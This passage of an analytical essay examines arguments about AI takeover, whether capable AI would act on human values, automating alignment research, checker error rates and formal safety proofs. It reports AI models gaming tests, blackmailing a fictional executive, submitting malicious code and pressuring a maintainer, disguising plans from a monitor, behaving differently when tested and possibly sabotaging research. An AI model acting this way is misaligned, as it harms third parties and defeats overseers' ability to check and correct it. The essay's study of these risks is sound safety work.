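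Karnofsky's argument is an improvement because people can check its assumptions. They can measure how much computing power a model needs to do a day's work. They can also test whether copies of the same model cooperate against their operators. The argument depends on this cooperation, which doesn't follow from the copies having the same ability, since hundreds of millions of them could each simply do their assigned work. The copies would also begin on computers that people own and can switch off, so they would still start at a disadvantage, though they would be much harder to watch than a single system.

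Even a successful AI population might not take anything from humans. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what else must be true for humans to lose power when AI systems gain it. Some kinds of power are in limited supply, so an AI that takes control of a country's army takes it from the government. But an AI that becomes able to cure cancer doesn't take that ability from anyone, and may make people more capable. A takeover argument therefore can't rest on extreme capability alone. It also has to say which kind of power the AI would get and why people couldn't keep enough of it to protect themselves.

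Humanity could also be disempowered without going extinct. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon's report for the research organisation RAND, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examined whether an AI could kill everyone by means that people can already describe. They started from the hypothesis that it couldn't, because humans are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it.

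The researchers thought that people would probably survive even if an AI set off every nuclear weapon in the world. They considered engineered diseases more dangerous, but a plague that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, whom the AI would have to find and kill. The third method was to manufacture huge quantities of gases that trap heat thousands of times more effectively than carbon dioxide, which could eventually make the planet uninhabitable. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by disease or by heating. In each case, though, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, get people's help or escape their notice, and keep itself running after they were gone.

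The study covers only known methods, so it won't reassure someone who expects a superintelligence to invent entirely new ones. But because the methods are known, governments can take specific precautions whatever they believe about superintelligence, by watching for large-scale production of these gases and restricting AI control of physical systems. The need for AI to survive without people is also a useful check on stories of sudden takeover, because an AI that killed everyone before it had robots to run the power stations would soon stop working.

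None of these arguments explains why an AI would want to take over. Paul Christiano, who had objected to the strictest version of the omnipotence test, addressed this in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Forbes Australia, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores, which isn't quite the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

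There is plenty of evidence that AI models game their tests. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tests. In one case, the model was supposed to write a faster program but instead returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. If a model that behaves this way becomes able to take control of the people and computers that grade it, doing so may be the most reliable way to get a high score, much as AIXI would seize its reward button. The model wouldn't need to hate anyone or have ambitions for the distant future to do this.

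That "if" is still a claim about capability, and cheating on a test is much easier than defeating the people who set it. A model might also learn to game particular tests without acquiring a general goal of controlling its graders. But Christiano's argument requires only that the AI be strong enough to overcome the safeguards people have in the next three years, some of which may be weak. Developers can test whether their safeguards are weak by attacking them, and they can study why models cheat while the models are still getting caught.

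## Proposals that rely on the system knowing what people want

A system can know what people meant and still do something else. Takeover stories often feature an AI that carries out its instructions in a way nobody wanted, and many readers find this hard to believe. They argue that a machine clever enough to outwit governments would surely understand what its makers meant, so it wouldn't follow an instruction literally with disastrous results. This argument is also an appeal to superintelligent capability, and it usually lacks a use premise, a claim that the system would act on what it understands.

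### Could a superintelligence misread a wish?

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the worry with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so an owner trying to save their mother from a burning building sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish "smaller than an entire human morality" is safe.

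Unlike the Pump, a superintelligence would have a mind. In 2006, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI that has learned to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard pointed out that this AI is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a human face.

The main example in Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) is an AI that has to maximise human pleasure and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know its own reasoning can fail, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it has to cut its searches short. It should therefore suspect a mistake when its programmers protest that they never wanted the drip. He thinks the story works only if the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question,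 which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects a machine with this flaw to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

But self-doubt only makes a system check its conclusions against its own goal. Suppose the AI's goal is to raise the reading on a pleasure meter, and it estimates that the drip would score 100 and an ordinary good life 60. The AI can learn from the protest what the programmers intended, but that gives it no reason to change either number. If its goal were to do what the programmers want, and the meter were only its best guess at that, the same protest should change its mind at once. Loosemore makes a good case for building the second system, but he doesn't show that a developer who tries to build it will succeed.

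Loosemore also discusses code that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replies that an AI required to check first would have to ask before rewiring anyone. Both are right, because Yudkowsky's warning applies to an AI scored on the programmers' satisfaction, while Loosemore's reply applies to one forbidden to act without their permission.

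### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized the standard reply as "the genie knows, but doesn't care." A superintelligence might understand your wish better than you do, but its understanding of the world doesn't determine what it tries to achieve. Bostrom's 2014 book gives the same answer, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to it. An AI with the goal of making people smile might tamper with their facial muscles even though it knew they didn't want that.

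In this reply, people meant something (the possibility premise) and the AI could find out what (the discovery premise). The only disputed claim is that the AI would therefore act on what it found.

Bensinger also argued that developers can't rely on telling an early AI to adopt good values once it is clever enough to understand them. They would have to put that instruction into the early system, which may not understand it, and they can't yet write out what "good values" means in code. The later superintelligence could tell them what they should have written, but by then it would already be acting on what they did write.

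Davis is more optimistic. He thinks understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, and that any AI skilled at manipulating people would have to solve it. Once that is solved, he finds it "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting the AI to behave morally. He suggests picking a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions. Davis offers this only as a minimum standard, enough to stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving us, and concedes that it would need an AI with a very powerful understanding.

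MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that you can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. It adds that developers can easily see whether a program is getting better at vision, whereas people disagree about ethics, and a system that gets ethics wrong may be just as powerful as one that gets it right. Developers who ask an AI to explain morality also need some reason to believe it is answering honestly.

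The point about strangers shows that an AI can understand what people want without behaving well. Davis's rule may still be a good one, and an AI that wanted to follow it would probably be much safer than one that didn't.

### Moral truth and the orthogonality thesis

A bolder version of the reassurance is that a superintelligence would discover what is morally right and do it, whatever its makers had programmed it to do. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that acting commits every agent to respecting the freedom and well-being of other agents. Some writers on AI have started from his argument, and others have argued that AIs with a few mild constraints would drift towards particular moralities.

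In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues against relying on a system's knowledge of what people want. He defends a version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no restriction on its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. Armstrong excludes goals that are too complicated for the agent to store or consult. He also excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be unintelligent won't stay intelligent for long.

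Armstrong imagines giving some goal *G* to AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximiser, and asking it to design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue *G* effectively. Anyone who thinks no such agent is possible has to say that AIXI would fail, even with unlimited resources. They also have to say that a human society with a million years and a strong motive would fail, and that no training or evolution could produce the agent. He finds these claims extraordinary.

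A follower of Gewirth could accept the implications on Armstrong's list. If good enough reasoning leads every agent to respect others, then every attempt to build a brilliant agent with a cruel goal will fail because the agent will reason its way out of the goal. The list shows how much this view implies but doesn't refute it, and Armstrong deliberately leaves the dispute about moral truth aside. He does mention intelligent people who did terrible things, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons experiments on prisoners, but a follower of Gewirth can reply that Ishii wasn't intelligent enough.

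That answer makes the view almost impossible to test on humans. It also has trouble with AIXI, whose definition has no step at which a moral discovery could change what it maximises. Denying that AIXI is fully rational doesn't make a machine that can out-plan everyone any less dangerous.

Even if the view is right, people may not welcome the result. Davis imagines a superintelligence agreeing with the king in *Gulliver's Travels* who calls humans "odious vermin", and replacing us with a worthier species. He would feel safer with an AI that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considered the question for itself.

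Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is mainly useful to AI designers as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. The thesis doesn't show that AIs are likely to have bad ones. Developers train AIs, largely on human writing and human feedback, rather than picking minds at random from all possible ones, and the thesis doesn't establish what goals that training tends to produce.

### Working out what people would want

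Other proposals give the AI a procedure for finding the right goal, instead of the goal itself. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew what you know. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI estimate what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed.

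The AI might give a strong, settled objection from 10% of people more weight than a muddled preference held by 60%. It would need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something, and it would give less weight to wishes that people today couldn't understand. If the answers were too chaotic, an AI early in its development would ask a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

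Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the appeal of this approach by imagining that the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they might have imposed an ideal of glorious death in battle on everyone after them. Giving the AI a procedure for working out what to value would have let it correct their mistakes. People with different values might also agree on such a procedure in advance, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to measure it.

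*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. The hunter-gatherer might come to care about such questions if he had all the computer scientist's knowledge, but it isn't obvious that an AI acting on his new wishes would help the man who wanted to be chief. Yudkowsky's discount for wishes that are hard to explain to the person's present self reduces this problem, but somebody has to decide how large the discount should be.

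Combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. One of Bostrom's ideas for settling conflicts between moral views is to have them negotiate, with a randomly chosen dictator if they can't agree. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of the participants truly want everyone else to suffer, and the world they want is 100 times as bad as a good world is good. The expected value of failing to agree is then

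0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is worse than nothing, so the other 99% would give up almost anything for a deal, and the 1% could demand nearly the whole future. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't clever enough to carry out his proposal.

Kruel's request for a named procedure is still fair, since the 2004 paper describes the central step only as "something complicated". But the proposal doesn't assume that a clever AI would want to help, because Yudkowsky asks the AI to discover what people want only after its developers have made sure that it will act on the answer. Arbital recommends the proposal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal, and advises them to give their first advanced AI a limited task instead.

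### Did language models remove a difficulty?

By 2023, people could ask a computer moral questions in English and usually get sensible answers. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they once did. He distinguished between understanding human values, giving people a usable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones (value identification), and caring about producing the good ones. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about producing good outcomes. But he argued that MIRI had also expected value identification to be hard, and that GPT-4 was close to doing it about as well as an ordinary person.

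Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said he had stressed the complexity of human values because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

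Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* says that the only safe genie is one that shares all your criteria for judging outcomes, which is a claim about what the genie values. In a note added in 2024, he points out that the essay's Outcome Pump isn't an AI. His 2004 paper calls choosing a good goal only moderately difficult and says the hard part is designing a goal system that doesn't wipe everyone out. A later MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, observes that people know why evolution made sex pleasurable and use contraceptives anyway. It concludes that a system clever enough to figure out the intended goals still has to be built to pursue them.

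Barnett also has good evidence. *Value identification problem*, a short page that Yudkowsky last edited in 2015, defines the problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and names the complexity of value as a central difficulty. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that beneficial behaviour is hard to specify, and so calls it "vital" to find a way for AIs to learn what to value. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. He treated learning the right objective and getting the system to pursue it as separate tasks.

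The clearest change is in when AI came to understand language. In 2010, someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Bensinger's 2013 argument had relied partly on an early AI being unable to understand what its makers meant. That part has failed, because developers can now write Davis's rule about admirable dead people in plain English, and a model can apply it sensibly to most ordinary cases. The argument that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it doesn't depend on when AI gains that understanding.

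People who discussed Barnett's essay disagreed about how much this helps. One pointed out that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, but nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and know little about the situation, while a language model could be part of the AI and follow its reasoning.

Another reader argued that better understanding makes *every* goal easier to specify. Suppose training favours simpler goals, halving the odds of a goal for each extra bit needed to describe it. If human values take 1,000 bits to specify and some harmful goal takes 900, the odds favour the harmful one by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. An AI with a better picture of the world might need only 200 bits for human values and 100 for the harmful goal, but the odds would be the same. These numbers are illustrative. Training can still rule out the harmful goal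 if the two goals lead to behaviour that developers can tell apart, but not if an AI with the harmful goal behaves well throughout training to keep that goal.

A model's moral judgement may also be good enough for giving advice but not for a stronger AI to optimise. If a much stronger AI searched for the outcome GPT-4 rated highest, it might find one that GPT-4 had rated wrongly. One commenter joked that it would turn the Earth into "SolidGoldMagikarp", a meaningless string that made some earlier models behave strangely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests avoiding this problem by building an AI that follows instructions safely, without asking it to push a long-term goal as far as it will go. Small errors in the AI's values should then matter much less, though it would still have to be motivated to follow instructions safely.

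### Models that know a rule and break it

A critic of the genie slogan can fairly ask how anyone knows that a language model predicts what people value without sharing those values. Nobody can yet read a model's motives directly with much confidence, so the best evidence is how it behaves when following a rule would put it at a disadvantage.

After o3 cheated on one of METR's programming tests in 2025, the researchers asked whether its solution fitted what the user had intended. It said no, so it hadn't misunderstood the task. In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional office, where a model reading company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair, and some noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going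 ahead. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

More recent evidence comes from July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer during an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

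While working, the model may have judged the attack harmful and gone ahead anyway, or it may never have considered whether the attack was harmful. People do both. The second fault might be easier to correct, for instance by making the model review each plan before acting, but in either case its knowledge of the norm didn't protect the maintainer.

Loosemore hoped that brain-like systems, which balance many considerations at once, would avoid the failures he associated with rigid logic. Today's models are neural networks, much closer to his preferred design, and in ordinary use they usually do what people mean, which supports his view and Barnett's. Their failures show that they can also act against norms they can state, so developers have to measure how often and under what conditions this happens. That is difficult because models may behave differently when they think they are being tested.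 In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate may not show how they would behave when they believed the situation was real.

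## Proposals that leave the alignment problem to AI

Many people expect a more capable AI to work out how to make a superintelligence care about the right things, because alignment is a research problem and AI is getting better at research. But people would have to trust the AI enough to use its answer, and they need that answer to know which AIs they can trust. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, would already have to be docile to explain how to keep it under control.

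OpenAI proposed to get around this by starting with a weaker system. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years to solve the problem and 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, run it on a vast scale and use it to align stronger systems step by step. To align the first researcher, the team planned to have AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. The podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes the goal as a "trustworthy" human-level researcher, and making it trustworthy is the hard part. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left, and Leike continued the work at Anthropic.

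The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the same strategy in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the research too. People might also be able to build an alignment MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence directly.

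This is a good reason to aim for the researcher first, but it doesn't show that people can build either system. Carlsmith also expects that an AI able to take over could do expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. If that's right, somebody will probably have a capable enough researcher before people lose control. The timing premise is then fairly plausible, but the use premise, that people could get the AI to do its best work on their behalf, is doubtful.

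### Checking instead of trusting

You can use an answer from someone you don't trust if you can check it. How much checking helps depends on how often the checker makes mistakes, especially how often it accepts a bad answer.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 proposals for aligning its successor, and 10% of them are sound. A checker passes 90% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones. It therefore passes 90 of the 100 sound proposals and 90 of the 900 unsound ones, so a proposal that passes is no better than a coin toss. If the checker passes only 0.1% of the unsound proposals, about one of them gets through, and 99% of what passes is sound. In general,

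share of passing proposals that are sound = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of all proposals that are sound, *s* is the chance that a sound one passes and *f* is the chance that an unsound one does. Raising *s* from 90% to 100% in the original example improves the result only from 50% to 53%. A checker can afford to throw away a lot of good work, but it can't afford to let much bad work through.

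A more capable AI may help by raising *p*. If half the proposals were sound, even the poor checker's result would be right 90% of the time. But an AI that is trying to get its work accepted can also search for mistakes that the checker misses, and a low error rate is only reassuring if the AI can't keep trying until something passes. Against a checker with an *f* of 0.1%, an AI that submits 1,000 independent unsound proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

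Mathematics is the best case, because *f* can be almost zero. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model.

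The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Lean would reject a false step whether the AI made it by mistake or to deceive people. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

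Sometimes the checking doesn't need special software. In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Anyone who can do the algebra can accept the result without knowing how or why the AI found it.

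### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Paul Christiano thinks much of this advantage carries over to other research. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every domain. He expected that before AI became catastrophically dangerous, it would help with alignment by suggesting ideas, noticing what was wrong with them and proposing changes. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He granted that AIs might fail to solve the alignment problem, just as people might.

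Christiano states most of this without argument, but it will be familiar to anyone who has refereed a paper, because reading about an experiment takes far less time than devising and running it.

However, a check that saves time can still have a high *f*. A referee can read in an afternoon a paper that took a year to write and still miss an error that invalidates it. Running a program to see whether it does its job is much easier than writing it, but establishing that it has no security holes can be harder than writing it, and reviewers have missed serious holes in widely used programs for years. Judging a proposal for aligning a superintelligence is more like checking for security holes, because the people judging it need to know that nothing important is wrong.

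Christiano also makes a complaint that applies to appeals to capability generally. He thinks Yudkowsky is suitably open-minded about the ways future AIs might find to cause trouble, but much less so about the ways future researchers might find to prevent it. A flaw in today's tools for understanding neural networks doesn't show that nobody will invent better ones, just as a flaw in one takeover plan doesn't rule out the others. This is a fair point, but the two cases differ because researchers have to recognise which of the proposed methods works before they rely on it.

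### Automated researchers at work

AI companies now use AI for a good deal of their research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

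Most of that work concerns AI research in general. At Anthropic, researchers have tested agents on alignment itself. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described giving nine Claude agents a small version of the problem that people will face if they have to supervise an AI that is smarter than they are. A model with half a billion parameters labels some examples, often wrongly, and a model with four billion has to learn from those labels. The aim is to get the larger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

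(accuracy with the method − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

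The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The correct labels were hidden, but the agents could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked. They submitted both possible answers to a question, keeping their other answers the same, and saw which one raised the score. On the programming task, the model was supposed to judge whether solutions were correct, but some agents ran the solutions to find out. After the researchers patched the system, the agents found other ways to cheat.

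*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken opinions and exploiting badly designed goals. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again, for up to two days. Depending on the fault, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

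For seven of the faults, 28 human safety researchers also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one every time. Chen and colleagues point out that the setup favoured the agents. The humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so being able to make many attempts is a real advantage.

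The result most relevant to OpenAI's original plan came from a smaller experiment in the same study, in which a weaker model worked on aligning a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 (158 against 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index). After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

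This is good evidence that AI can take over some alignment work, at least when the gap between the two models is small. But Sonnet was trying to raise a score that measured only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in a few it tried to disguise forbidden plans from the program that reviewed them. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. The researchers later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping the word "Reliably".

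### Research that nobody can score

The qualifier "well-characterized" is important because agents can improve a score quickly once people have decided what to measure, but deciding what to measure is a large part of alignment research. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) therefore groups test design with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because it gives an AI no clear sign of progress to learn from.

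Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. In some research, people only have to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they have a good record of doing so. In philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they can do little except think, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Alignment includes all of these. Researchers can measure whether a new training method reduces lying on a test. It is much harder to find out by experiment whether an AI that passes every such test would also behave well when it could seize power, because nobody can safely give it the chance.

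*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that leaving alignment research to AI could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI by mistake, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. The paper considers a series of AI systems, each of which helps to produce the safety assessment for the next. If human judges can't recognise certain mistakes, training an AI on their approval will remove only the mistakes they notice, so the training itself raises *f* in the earlier calculation. The AIs may also make mistakes that no human would make, or rely on arguments that nobody can follow. Current models already misreport their work when a task is hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible programming tasks.

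Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption about how AI systems learn, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. Copies of the same AI, trained on the same data, are likely to share assumptions that nobody has written down.

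Scientists usually discover such errors eventually, when later experiments fail or a machine doesn't work. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because the experiment that exposes a mistake might be the release of a misaligned AI. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly argued that AI companies can eventually judge from their revenue whether they have made AI more capable, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether they have made it aligned. Work on capabilities may therefore be easier to automate, and could advance faster than work on alignment.

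Carlsmith is more hopeful, because AI could do an enormous amount of ordinary experimental work on checking. For example, researchers could hide errors in a set of papers and count how many a team of people and AIs catches. That would give a direct estimate of *f*, at least for the kinds of error they thought to plant. They could also train an AI on work that people can judge, then study how well it does work that people can't judge. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this will always be enough. He doubts, for instance, that AI assistance would let a typical online gig worker judge new research in string theory.

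Carlsmith's analysis changes if the AI is scheming, that is, secretly working towards its own goals. Such an AI could sabotage its research in ways designed to escape notice, or hold back good ideas while appearing to do its best. A perfect checker would catch the sabotage, but it couldn't reveal ideas that the AI never submitted. Carlsmith therefore thinks people must either prevent scheming, detect it, or find a way to get good work out of an AI that is scheming, which he finds frightening. He also has the more mundane worry that people might have a good automated researcher and not give it enough time or computing power.

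In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described the ordering problem almost exactly in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that there is no satisfactory theory of how an AI's training carries over to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon "without the help of more powerful AI". In the meantime, OpenAI has relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This is becoming less dependable, partly because models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI may therefore need a stronger AI to develop the theory while its best way of checking such an AI is becoming less reliable. Pachocki wants to direct automated research at alignment and monitoring, and to slow down when confidence in them falls behind. Slowing down matters a great deal, because the hope that AI will help doesn't justify building the next system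 before anyone can check it.

### Replacing trust with proof

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should have to come with a mathematical proof that they meet requirements set by people. AI would write most of the programs and proofs. Nobody would need to trust that AI, or even understand its proofs, because a simple program could check them. This answers the ordering problem and gives people a rare advantage over a superintelligence, which can't do what a correct proof rules out.

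In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration. His group trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. He suggested making it illegal to build human-level AI without at least a numerical bound on the danger, as it is illegal to sell a drug without one.

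In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposed a programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the AI will have only acceptable effects.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, focuses on the model of the world that a proof relies on. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. A proof about an AI's effects would therefore apply only to a simplified description of the world. Engineers have known this for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that people who recommend proofs for AI safety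 have mostly dismissed it.

A well-known brain-teaser illustrates the difficulty. Two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at 75 and 25 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 150. How far does the bird fly before the trains collide? The gap closes at 100 miles per hour, so the bird flies for an hour and covers 150 miles. Davis (2018) translated this problem into formal logic in *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics*. Even with thirty years' practice, Davis needed some hours and nearly two pages of symbols. The phrase "flies back and forth" alone required two complicated formulas.

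AI could probably do the translation much faster now, but the theorem would still describe a flight no bird could make. After 20 trips, the trains are less than 10 centimetres apart, and the bird has infinitely many trips still to make. Lean could still certify the answer of 150 miles, because it follows from the assumptions. The mistake is harmless here, but an AI looking for a way around a safety proof would have a reason to look for exactly the places where the proof's model differs from the world.

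Defenders of the approach can reply that a model can be inexact if it is deliberately pessimistic, like the safety margin on a bridge, so that the real world is always safer than the model. They also expect AI to get much better at writing models and proofs, and argue that stronger attackers will make proofs more necessary. Given this year's results, the prediction about proofs is reasonable. But a better model of biology requires new measurements, and someone has to decide what a cautious rule should protect. To prove that a laboratory machine will never make a dangerous virus, you would need a rule that defines which genetic sequences are dangerous. If an AI writes that rule, people have to judge whether it is right, because Lean can't.

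Davis notes that even for ordinary software, a complete statement of what a complex program should do can be almost as long as the program and harder to read. Proofs work best when the requirement is much simpler than the code. Many useful safety requirements are this simple, such as that a program inside a sealed environment can't read files outside it, that a payment never goes out without two approvals, or that a log keeps every command an AI has issued. Chip designers already work this way, proving that small parts of a design are correct and testing the rest.

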